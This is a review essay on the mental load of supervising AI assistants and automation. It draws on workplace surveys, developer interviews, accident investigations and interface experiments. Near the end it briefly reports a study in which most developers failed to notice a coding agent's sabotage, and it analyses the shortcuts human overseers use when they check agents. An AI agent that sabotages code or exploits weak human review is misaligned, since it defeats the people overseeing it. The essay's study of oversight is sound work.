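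The same person could plausibly have less burnout and more fatigue. Rock and Weller (2026) point out in their commentary *AI is frying our brains* that someone who hands over simple tasks, such as writing emails, is left with only demanding work. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators. A manager might be glad to stop doing expense reports but still miss the half hour when she didn't have to think hard.

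### Why managers reported less of it

ITPro gives the share of people who reported brain fry in several kinds of job:

| Job | Share reporting brain fry |
|---|---|
| Marketing | 26% |
| Human resources | 19% |
| Software engineering | 18% |
| IT | 16% |
| Management and leadership | about 9% |
| All AI users | 14% |

The low figure for managers may partly be chance. If 100 managers answered, 9% would be nine people, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 16%. The list also mixes fields of work with seniority, so the researchers may have counted a marketing director under marketing. Axios quotes a finance director who, after going back and forth with AI, could no longer tell whether the result made sense and had to stop until the next day.

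If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that managers leave the AI tools to their staff. A department head who receives a finished report doesn't see the drafts that an analyst rejected. Her load stays low because the analyst did the checking. That saving fails Simon's test if the analyst's load rises by more than hers falls. According to Axios, the people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. A leader who runs a group of agents herself may therefore resemble the software engineers in this table more than the managers.

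### Whether AI caused the fatigue

The wording of the main question makes the 14% hard to interpret. To say yes, people had to decide that AI had caused their fatigue, and they may have been wrong. The question also asked whether they had "ever" experienced this fatigue, so someone who felt it for one afternoon counts the same as someone who feels it every day.

The comparison between high and low oversight doesn't depend on people's own explanations, but nobody assigned oversight at random. Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, told Axios that the team did the study partly because they had seen this happening to people considered high performers. Such people may get more AI tools and more of every other kind of work.

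An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 of 200 workers have a heavy workload, and that 60 of them oversee a lot of AI, compared with 20 of the 100 with a light workload. Suppose also that 24% of people with a heavy workload become exhausted and 8% of those with a light one, however much AI they oversee. Exhaustion will then affect 20% of the people who oversee a lot of AI and 13% of the rest, even though overseeing AI has no effect on exhaustion. Researchers can adjust for workload if they measure it well, but not for causes they didn't think to ask about.

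Mood can produce a similar pattern because the same person rated both the oversight and the fatigue. Someone who is worn out may rate everything about the job as more demanding.

BCG's abstract of the article says that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and the experiments and records described earlier make it more plausible, but the survey doesn't test it. BCG is also a consultancy, and companies that worry about brain fry are potential clients. (It has an equally strong interest in clients who are keen on AI, so it is hard to say which way this would bias the study.)

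The evidence on decisions is weaker still. People with brain fry reported more mistakes, and Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026) reports that they had 33% higher decision fatigue. ITPro restates this as a third of them having decision fatigue, which is a different claim. Both claims are about how people felt when making decisions. The researchers also cited a 2018 Gartner report that put the cost of bad decisions at $150 million a year for a firm with $5 billion in revenue. That figure predates today's AI assistants, so it can't show how much they add to the cost.

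The figures on quitting are easier to trust because people can report their own intentions. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others. But a job that people want to leave for other reasons may also exhaust them, so brain fry may not explain the difference.

### Eight months in one firm

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology firm of about 200 people. Rock and Weller call the study ethnographic, meaning that the researchers learned about the work by spending time with the people who did it. Researchers who stay in a workplace for months can see changes that a single questionnaire misses.

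The research found that AI intensified work instead of freeing up time and mental space. In Rogelberg's summary, people had more to do, more information to process and less separation between work and the rest of their lives. This led to more burnout and eventually made the firm less efficient.

The finding on boundaries seems to conflict with the randomised Copilot experiment, in which people who used the assistant worked less outside normal hours. This may be because jobs in the experiment probably stayed much the same, whereas in a small technology firm where many people use AI, everyone can start more projects and colleagues may come to expect it. The number of tasks could then grow faster than the assistant reduces the time each one takes.

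Ranganathan and Ye studied only one firm, so their study can't show how common this is, and it had no comparison firm without AI. The Copilot experiment is better evidence that an assistant can save time, but Ranganathan and Ye's study is more useful for understanding what people do with that time. Their leaders largely decide how it is used. A chief executive who asks for more drafts because they can be written faster will probably also have more to read.

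### Why studies of burnout disagree

Fang, Han and Ma (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, reviewed 43 studies, 20 of which measured burnout or one of its main components. They attribute many of the conflicting results to differences in what the AI does. AI that helps with a task was generally associated with less burnout, while AI that monitors workers or allocates their tasks was associated with more. Studies of how people perceive AI, such as whether they fear it will replace them, had mixed results.

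Some of the studies behind this pattern are:

| People studied | Role of the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 263 US clinicians | Writes notes | Share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% |
| 57 US clinicians | Writes notes | Fell from 42.1% to 35.1%, which could be chance |
| 953 delivery riders in China | Manages the riders | More algorithmic management, more burnout |
| 6,726 radiologists in China | Use of AI in radiology | Odds of burnout 20% higher among users |
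| 197 Australian workers | Use of generative AI | No significant link |

The distinction between helpful AI and monitoring is sensible, but the difference in results could come partly from how each was studied. Most studies of helpful AI followed clinicians before and after they got a tool, whereas most studies of monitoring surveyed workers once. All three randomised studies tested helpful AI in healthcare.

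Radiologists who used AI reported more burnout, even though AI in radiology mostly helps with reading images and would be expected to reduce it. Fang and colleagues classify this study under use and perception instead of assistance, which makes the overall pattern more consistent. Overworked departments may be quicker to buy AI, or checking its findings may add to the work.

The review helps to explain why an emergency doctor with an AI scribe may feel better while a delivery rider managed by an algorithm feels worse. It is much less useful for understanding leaders, because supervising AI is not one of its categories. Unlike the doctor, who gets help with a task she already had, a manager of ten AI agents has a new task, and unlike the rider, she does the monitoring. Fang and colleagues also excluded commercial reports and studied burnout, while the clearest complaint in the BCG survey was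 mental fatigue.

### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, which sells such agents.

Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed what the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and divided tasks into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning unless prompted. Afterwards they reviewed its output.

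The earlier formula for net saving left out this preparation. It also counted checking only once, but developers said they had to review the code again after every correction because the agent might have changed something else. Suppose an agent saves a developer 90 minutes of writing, planning takes her 20 minutes, and each review takes another 20. She saves 50 minutes if the first version is right, but only 10 if it needs two corrections, because she then has to review the code three times.

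Developers found the agent's code harder to review than their own. One spent a long time trying to change just a font size because the agent had written the code. Another still read every line in serious projects because colleagues in meetings relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. For prototypes, developers were happy to let the agent work freely.

To save effort, they used four shortcuts:

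- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, or the agent's summary of it, for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these as necessary adaptations, since nobody can inspect everything. That is fair for the first three if the stakes are low, but the last one removes checks where the supervisor is least able to notice a mistake. One developer read every line of a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, decided that the code "looked legit", and released it. Another gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more if they agreed, although both agents may make the same mistake.

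Leaders probably use similar shortcuts with people. A chief executive who has approved a plan tends to assume that her staff followed it. But a developer can test within a minute whether code works, and leaders can rarely check a business decision that quickly.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers gave agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is why the developers seldom needed to watch the agents work. Someone who let an agent work for a whole day would discover any mistake much later.

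*Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026), a column by a software engineering researcher, describes another source of load. Engineers who ask AI for a moderately complex feature get long answers with alternative versions and optional extras, and have to work out which fit their system. Garousi also expects senior engineers to take on more of the reviewing. The column draws on his own projects and eight sources, seven of them blogs and similar pieces by practitioners, so it shows what engineers complain about but not how common the complaints are.

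### Approving without evaluating

The developers described shortcuts they knew they were taking. People can also stop checking without realising it, and then they can't report it accurately. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, eight of them students, about times they had accepted AI's work without evaluating it.

Some had done so deliberately, because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. Several checked less once the AI had performed well a few times. They could stay busy without thinking about the content, answering the agent with little more than "yes", "no" or a request to fix something. One person said that when very busy, "I might not even realize" it was happening. Another noticed only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

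Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people with at least basic programming skills each use an agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, so these two tasks tested the second shortcut.

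Participants fixed the hidden mistake in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After they saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to review its own work. Nearly all of them would have truthfully answered "yes" to a survey asking whether they had checked the code.

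People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. When someone rated their checking as more thorough than usual, they had usually spent longer on the task and were more likely to have found the mistake. People who gave high ratings overall were not reliably more thorough than people who gave low ones.

If ratings of fatigue work the same way, comparing people who do a lot of oversight with people who do little, as the BCG survey did, is a weak method. Researchers would do better to ask the same managers to rate their fatigue on days when they supervise many agents and on days when they supervise few. Even then, a manager's confidence would be poor evidence of whether she had missed something.

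### What the organisation provides

How well people supervise AI also depends on the tools and support their employer provides. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used agents set up by another team, and didn't think their own team could choose the AI model. According to Rogelberg, people in the BCG survey reported less brain fry where managers provided training and support. This may be because support helps, or because managers who provide it also run calmer departments.

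In healthcare research, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) uses a framework that includes organisational sources of risk. One is "invisible automation", an organisation's poor ways of keeping people aware of what its automated systems are doing and deciding. In a hospital with this problem, even a conscientious, well-rested clinical lead might not know that an AI tool had started to misread scans.

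Macrae applied the framework to 40 interviews with 35 people who worked on AI in English healthcare. About half were regulators or others who set national standards, while only six were clinicians and three were healthcare managers. The interviews took place between 2019 and 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. They concern the safety of the whole system, so they are a better guide to what a hospital should provide than to its supervisors' cognitive load.

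### Officers and their staffs

Military officers describe overload that began before AI assistants arrived. In an article for the U.S. Army War College (2026), a team of mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels writes that the Army collects more data than its command posts can make sense of. Staffs spend hours getting information out of disconnected systems, reconciling contradictions and formatting the results for briefings. When time is short, they often have to choose arbitrarily what to include, so their commanders receive briefings that look polished but reflect those choices.

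This is another example of uncertainty absorption, although March and Simon's subordinates drew conclusions from the evidence, while these officers may run out of time to look at it. An AI assistant that searched all the systems could help a great deal, but the team argues that language models are too unreliable for planning. It proposes software that uses formal logic to retrieve facts from trusted sources. Such software might prevent invented facts, but somebody would still have to decide which facts the commander needs.

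In this article, the team argues for its own idea rather than reporting a survey, and it doesn't say how many officers share this experience. But its members have commanded units and served in different branches of the Army, so their description of staff work deserves some weight.

It also suggests another reason to be careful with the low figure for managers in the BCG survey. A commander who reads only the polished briefing might honestly report that her load is moderate and her information is good. Her staff might have left out half the reports because they had no time to read them, and researchers would have to question the staff too to find that out.

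## Accident and incident reports

After an accident, investigators can question a commander and her staff, then compare their answers with what the machines recorded. Few surveys allow this. A good investigation can establish what information was available, what the people in charge saw and what they did about it, but only for days when something went wrong.

### Alarm floods at two plants

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and failed to close. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, draining the water that cooled the reactor, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local group Three Mile Island Alert. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, but they didn't realise that the first valve was open. A light on the panel had gone out, which showed only that the valve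 had received the signal to close, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The President's Commission on the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The control panel was huge, and some key indicators were out of the operators' sight. Alarms meant little even on a normal day because at least 52 were always lit, according to a shift supervisor's testimony.

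The President's Commission thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation but called it seriously deficient in an accident. The engineering firm Burns and Roe had never systematically evaluated how well the design would work in an accident. An AI assistant that a company tests only during normal operation could have the same weakness.

The operators also had not received a warning that already existed. More than a year earlier, an engineer at another utility had analysed what it means when the water level rises in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, while the pressure falls. The reactor's manufacturer and the nuclear regulator received his analysis, but according to the President's Commission, nobody notified the utilities. The operators had too much irrelevant information and too little that was relevant, a combination Ackoff had described in managers.

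Fifteen years later, an electrical storm disrupted the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. Staff tried to steady the plant through the five hours of alarms that preceded the explosion. Liquid was flowing into a vessel but couldn't leave because a control valve was shut, though the control system showed it as open. The liquid eventually overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, one of them broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

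In the 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists excessive alarms among the causes, along with screens that gave no overview of the process. It also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. A supervisor is there to make that decision, but someone making small corrections in response to 25 alarms a minute has little chance to consider it.

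The investigators recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor and making the safety-critical ones easy to distinguish. The EEMUA guide followed in 1999. Its basic rule is that every alarm must require a response from the operator. Engineers therefore review alarms one at a time, write down the cause, the right response and the time available, and remove any that need no response. In normal operation, an operator should get no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average. Only about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority, and about 80% should have the lowest.

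These rules can reduce the number of alarms in a flood, but they can't correct false signals, and both control rooms had a false indication of a valve's position. A good alarm filter at Three Mile Island might have shortened the list of alarms without correcting the operators' wrong belief about the valve. Software that prioritizes alarms based on the state of the plant could even have made things worse, because it might have relied on the same false indication.

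### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and fighters. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's crew shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes combined data from radar and other sensors and displayed them on consoles and large screens. Its tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), but the crew told Captain Will Rogers that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

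The first mistake came when an operator picked up a military identification signal and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The signal appeared only once and probably came from a military plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator's equipment kept listening to the area around the airfield unless he moved the setting by hand. The crew then entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that this made it a "positive, authoritative identification". This was an example of March and Simon's uncertainty absorption, but it happened in seconds and through a computer label instead of a subordinate's report.

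One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and a sailor checked the published flight schedule but found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness of the room, a time-zone change and the flight's late departure.

The second mistake concerned altitude. A petty officer reported over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, and repeated this in every gap in the traffic because he feared that officers busy with the gunboats would forget the aircraft. His own console should have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence had a similar console in front of him but passed the report on without looking at it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Captain Rogers kept his own screen on the gunboats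 and relied on what he heard.

The Department of Defense investigators brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story misperceives facts that don't fit it. *The Vicennes incident* examines a different explanation, that the crew confused the computer-assigned track numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft. Someone may then have read a correct altitude for the wrong plane. Stress could contribute to either mistake, but a clearer display would do much more to prevent confusion over track numbers than to prevent scenario fulfillment.

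Military researchers sometimes use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. But the investigation found that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The system did have the correct altitude and a civilian transponder code, which the crew mostly overlooked or explained away. Teaching a crew to trust the computer's advice would not help much if the computer gave none and nobody looked at the data.

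The senior reviewers disagreed about whether the false altitude changed the decision. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision. If Crowe was right, an assistant that displayed the true altitude would have given Rogers more accurate information but might not have saved the airliner.

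Crowe nevertheless recommended redesigning the displays to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted senior air-defence officers to confirm important reports before passing them on. Crist suggested that the Navy use battle simulations to measure how people perform under peak overload. Both reviewers concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had.

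### Patriot in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system had misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

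The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, identified several causes. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone". Patriot worked largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust it. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but the war involved only nine engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Mistaking even a tiny share of friendly aircraft for missiles was therefore enough to cause deaths.

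Hawley, who worked for the Army Research Laboratory, traces the operators' trust in Patriot back many years. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fully fix the problem or cover it in training. Crews practised fixed routines, and inexperienced people often held key positions. The organisation's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had predicted that operators would lose skills they did not practise.

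| | USS Vincennes | Patriot batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the system | Correct altitude, but a wrong label entered by the crew | Wrong classification made by software |
| What people relied on | Colleagues' spoken reports | The software |
| What they failed to do | Check a report against the console | Question the classification |
| Main remedies | Clearer displays, confirmation of reports | More operator control, better training |

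The cases suggest that people under time pressure can ignore correct information from a machine and act on incorrect information, but they don't show that overload caused both errors. The Vincennes officers clearly had too much to do, since they were dealing with a disabled gun, two groups of boats and an aircraft at once. In the Patriot case, the evidence points more to training, design and culture, and a crew with nothing else to do might have trusted the software just as much. The experiments on automation bias, including the one with West Point cadets, are better suited to separating these causes.

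The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley also quotes its recommendation for simulations with "unbriefed surprises", which would test whether crews could still think for themselves. However, more control adds work, and full control did not prevent the Vincennes officers' error. An operator who must confirm every target without enough time or an independent source of information has little more than formal authority.

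### A checklist instead of a filter

Some overload has a much simpler remedy. In October 1935, an experienced test pilot took off in Boeing's new bomber, later known as the B-17, at a US Army flying competition. The plane rose about 300 metres, stalled and crashed, killing him and another crew member. The crew had forgotten to release a lock that stops the control surfaces moving while the plane is on the ground. *How Technology Can Evolve Without Overwhelming Our Brainpower* (Harrison, 2025) quotes a newspaper that called the four-engined aircraft "too much airplane for one man to fly".

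The Army responded with a checklist, an index card that listed the steps for take-off, flight and landing. The card stored the steps outside the pilot's memory, which is one of Simon's two ways to save attention, and left him with all the same instruments and information. He could also easily verify the card by reading all of it and checking whether each step made sense.

Pilots then flew the aircraft 1.8 million miles without an accident, according to Harrison. The card may not fully explain that record, because there was no comparison group without it and pilots also became more familiar with the aircraft. The card suited the problem because the crew had forgotten a step in a known sequence.

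A checklist would have been less useful at Three Mile Island, where the operators didn't know which problem they had. On the Vincennes, it might have helped to add a step in which the crew read the altitude from the console before reporting it. This would have taken a few seconds and, unlike a filter, wouldn't have required software to determine in advance which of the captain's problems mattered most.

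### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study failures, so they rarely learn how often the same arrangement worked. The day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. The Department of Defense investigation mentions this in one sentence. Nobody reconstructed what Halsey's crew saw, whether they were overloaded, or whether somebody misread a console and a colleague caught the mistake.

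Unless investigators compare accidents with upsets that ended safely, they can easily blame whatever was present in the accidents. For example, if alarm floods occurred in eight of ten plant accidents but also in eight of ten upsets that ended safely, they would not help predict which upsets become accidents.

The Patriot case is unusual because the number of successes is known. American units made 11 engagements, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft. That is a terrible rate for a crew deciding whether to trust a target on the screen, but the two shootings occurred over about 41,000 friendly flights, or roughly one in 20,000. A commander could not decide from either figure alone whether to leave the automatic mode on, because she would also need to know how many missiles a slower, manual crew would miss.

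Hindsight is harder to correct for. An investigator who knows that a valve was open can pick out the few signs of it among a hundred alarms, but the operators had to find them without knowing what was wrong. Recordings don't solve this. The Vincennes tapes preserved what the radar detected, but the data from the display system could not be extracted, so investigators had to rely on testimony for what Rogers and his main air-defence adviser had looked at and done at their consoles.

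The investigators may also have a stake in the findings. American officers investigated the Vincennes incident, and Crowe assigned the principal responsibility to Iran. His view that a false altitude probably made little difference may be correct, but it also favoured the Navy. Crist's disagreement is valuable because he came from the same armed forces and criticised the air-defence adviser by name.

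Early accounts of newer AI systems can be even less reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite press reporting that American commanders in the 2026 war against Iran used Maven to get information in minutes instead of hours or days. The faster information could have given them more time to think or more decisions to make. According to initial reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify suspected militants, had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and attribute how Israel used the system to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept. If they are right, giving the operators more time would not have changed the most important decision.

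## Tests of designs and work rules

Few organisations can allow more time for each decision, although that would be the simplest remedy for overload. Designers have instead changed what an assistant shows and when, and employers can change the rules for working with it. Each remedy also takes some attention, which has to be subtracted from the attention it saves.

### Grouping alarms by task

As power grids have become more complicated, control rooms have usually added applications and screens. Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, argued in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that operators could no longer supervise everything on dozens of screens. Their proposed assistant would sort alarms and other information by task, rank the tasks, and show the operator only what the current task requires, with recommendations, ideally in a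 single interface. They call this "hypervision".

This might reduce Reg's eight pages of alarms to two tasks, keeping the rest of the plant running and lowering the level in the surge tank. But the software could also group the surge tank alarm with the consequences of the reactor trip. Reg would then be even less likely to see it than when it was on page five.

The 2020 paper proposes a design but reports no test of it. One of its more promising ideas is for the assistant to forecast workload and spread it across the operators in a control room. That would address sudden spikes, which Knisely and colleagues linked to worse performance, as well as the average load.

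RTE has since taken part in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project covering power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project has produced a hypervision tool and an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, including ways to assess workload and trust. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the assistant, now named AINETUS, will be open to outside developers. However, no figures for operators' workload with the tool seem to have appeared.

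GridOptions, the tool that TenneT's operators already use, does a narrower job. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions showed that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%. This is a benefit to the grid, but little evidence about the operators' attention. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* adds that such tools still send information only from software to operator, whereas the 2020 proposal was for the two to exchange it.

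### Showing the software's reasons

A supervisor may find automation easier to judge if the screen shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers call this transparency. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent versions of a system. About half had military settings. In one pair of experiments, icons showed a robot's battery level, what it was prioritizing, and how much time it expected to lose.

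The extra information seemed to help most when people had to judge the software's proposals or supervise it and step in. In several experiments with proposals, people accepted more of the correct plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. Results were more mixed when people only watched.

Mental load rose in only two experiments. People looked at the display for longer in one, and NASA-TLX scores rose in the other, mainly on the physical demand scale, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. The review concludes that transparency can improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people judge proposals or supervise. This conclusion is too strong, because some experiments had as few as ten participants and could easily have missed a moderate rise in load. In addition, 12 of the 17 experiments tested non-experts, typically students or members of the public.

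Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments, which the review includes, are more relevant to control rooms because they tested licensed nuclear operators. When displays showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled, operators found the work less complex and responded faster to upsets. In the third experiment, software ran the start-up of a whole plant, and separate screens described its activities. With these screens, operators' workload and awareness did not change, but they detected fewer deviations and verified less information. The extra screens may have drawn attention away from the plant, but the task also differed, so the results can't show that the position of the information caused the different outcomes.

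Reasons can also make people too willing to agree. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in which the AI showed which features had led to its prediction. This worked no better than showing the AI's confidence, and made people more likely to adopt the advice whether or not it was correct. The result may differ from those of the experiments with proposals because participants in those experiments could check a plan against known facts, such as a drone's fuel or the time it needed. A plant manager can check a reason like "the level has risen for 12 minutes" by looking at the gauge, but a list of the factors behind a forecast gives her much less to check.

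### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another remedy makes people think about a problem before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions. People either decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button to see it. The analysis covers 199 online participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. The simulated AI's advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

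The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove, and how difficult they found the task.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a pause, a first answer or a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Difficulty (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

The forced pauses clearly reduced automation bias on this measure, although people still did much worse with wrong advice than with no advice. When Buçinca and colleagues looked at whether people had chosen both ingredients correctly, the rate of following wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

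Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the pauses also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that people were right about 72% of the time when they received correct advice at once, and about 67% when they had to pause. The pauses therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when it was right. At those rates, they would improve overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice was wrong. The five-point drop may be due to chance, and following bad advice often does more harm than ignoring good advice. But with an assistant that is right 99% of the time, a pause before every recommendation could easily do more harm than good.

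Pausing also takes time, which the equal difficulty ratings don't measure. They come from a single question about how difficult the task was, and a person can find a task easy while waiting half a minute for each answer. At that rate, a supervisor who gets 60 recommendations a day would spend 30 minutes waiting.

Steyvers and Kumar report mixed results from other tests of timing. Some found that deciding before seeing the AI's advice improved accuracy, while others found no difference. Delays sometimes helped, and people caught more of the AI's errors when they had more time to look at its answer. Most of the experiments lasted one session, so they can't show whether a busy manager would start entering arbitrary first answers just to see the advice.

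Deciding first also conflicts with the purpose of a summary, because a leader can't form her own view of 40 reports without reading them, the work the assistant was meant to save her. The method makes more sense for a few important decisions, such as restarting a plant. An organisation can sometimes make time for thought by asking for advice earlier. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe air traffic planning up to seven days ahead, which gives staff ample time to review automated recommendations.

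### One screen for several agents

Developers who run several coding agents at once can miss an agent that has stopped to ask a question, or forget which window belongs to which task. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers about such problems and built a tool with three parts. A planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other, so that two agents don't edit the same file. A log records what each agent has done. A dashboard shows the state of every agent and highlights those that need the developer.

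The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, then tested ParallelPilot on 16 of the company's developers. Each developer did two sets of six small programming tasks, one with ParallelPilot and one without it, and had up to 20 minutes for each set. The order varied between developers.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
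| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers finished 63% more tasks per minute and found the agents much easier to track. The differences in control and redirection could be due to chance. Most participants had little experience running agents in parallel, and they watched a five-minute video about supervising agents before using the tool, which may explain some of the improvement.

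The test also didn't require anyone to review the code, which is a large part of a supervisor's job. A dashboard helps supervisors notice sooner that an agent needs attention, but it doesn't shorten the time they need to check the agent's work. If each finished task had needed five minutes of review, the developers would have spent about 37 minutes on 4.19 tasks without the tool and 42 minutes on 5.69 tasks with it, and the gain would have shrunk from 63% to about 20%.

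Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect a coding agent's sabotage. Even with an explicit warning on screen, 56% accepted the malicious code. The team therefore recommends pairing an overview with easy access to the underlying evidence. Its result probably applies best to other people who hand out short, separate tasks. A department head whose agents work for days would have more to remember between visits and might need the log more than the dashboard.

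### Sending the leader only the most important cases

A dashboard shows a leader which agents are waiting, but she may not have time for all of them. An assistant can treat her attention as a fixed amount and choose which cases should get it. The alert threshold described earlier instead fixes how serious a case must be and lets the number of cases vary.

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, turned the idea into a competition that attracted 100 participants. Their AI agents ran a simulated power grid and could send alarms to an imaginary operator. Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention budget, which recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three.

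An alarm earned points only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and it earned the most at 35 minutes, when an operator would still have time to study the problem. An alarm for the wrong area lost a third of its points. The penalty for a blackout without a valid alarm was 200 points, and the reward for avoiding a blackout altogether was 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%. These rules discourage both silence and constant alarms. No operators took part, so the budget is an assumption about human attention.

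The method for choosing cases has three steps. The assistant estimates the chance that its own answer to each case is wrong. It multiplies that chance by the harm a wrong answer would do. It then sends the leader the cases with the largest products. Suppose there are four cases and she has time for two:

| Case | Chance that the machine is wrong | Harm if it is wrong | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
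| 1 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |

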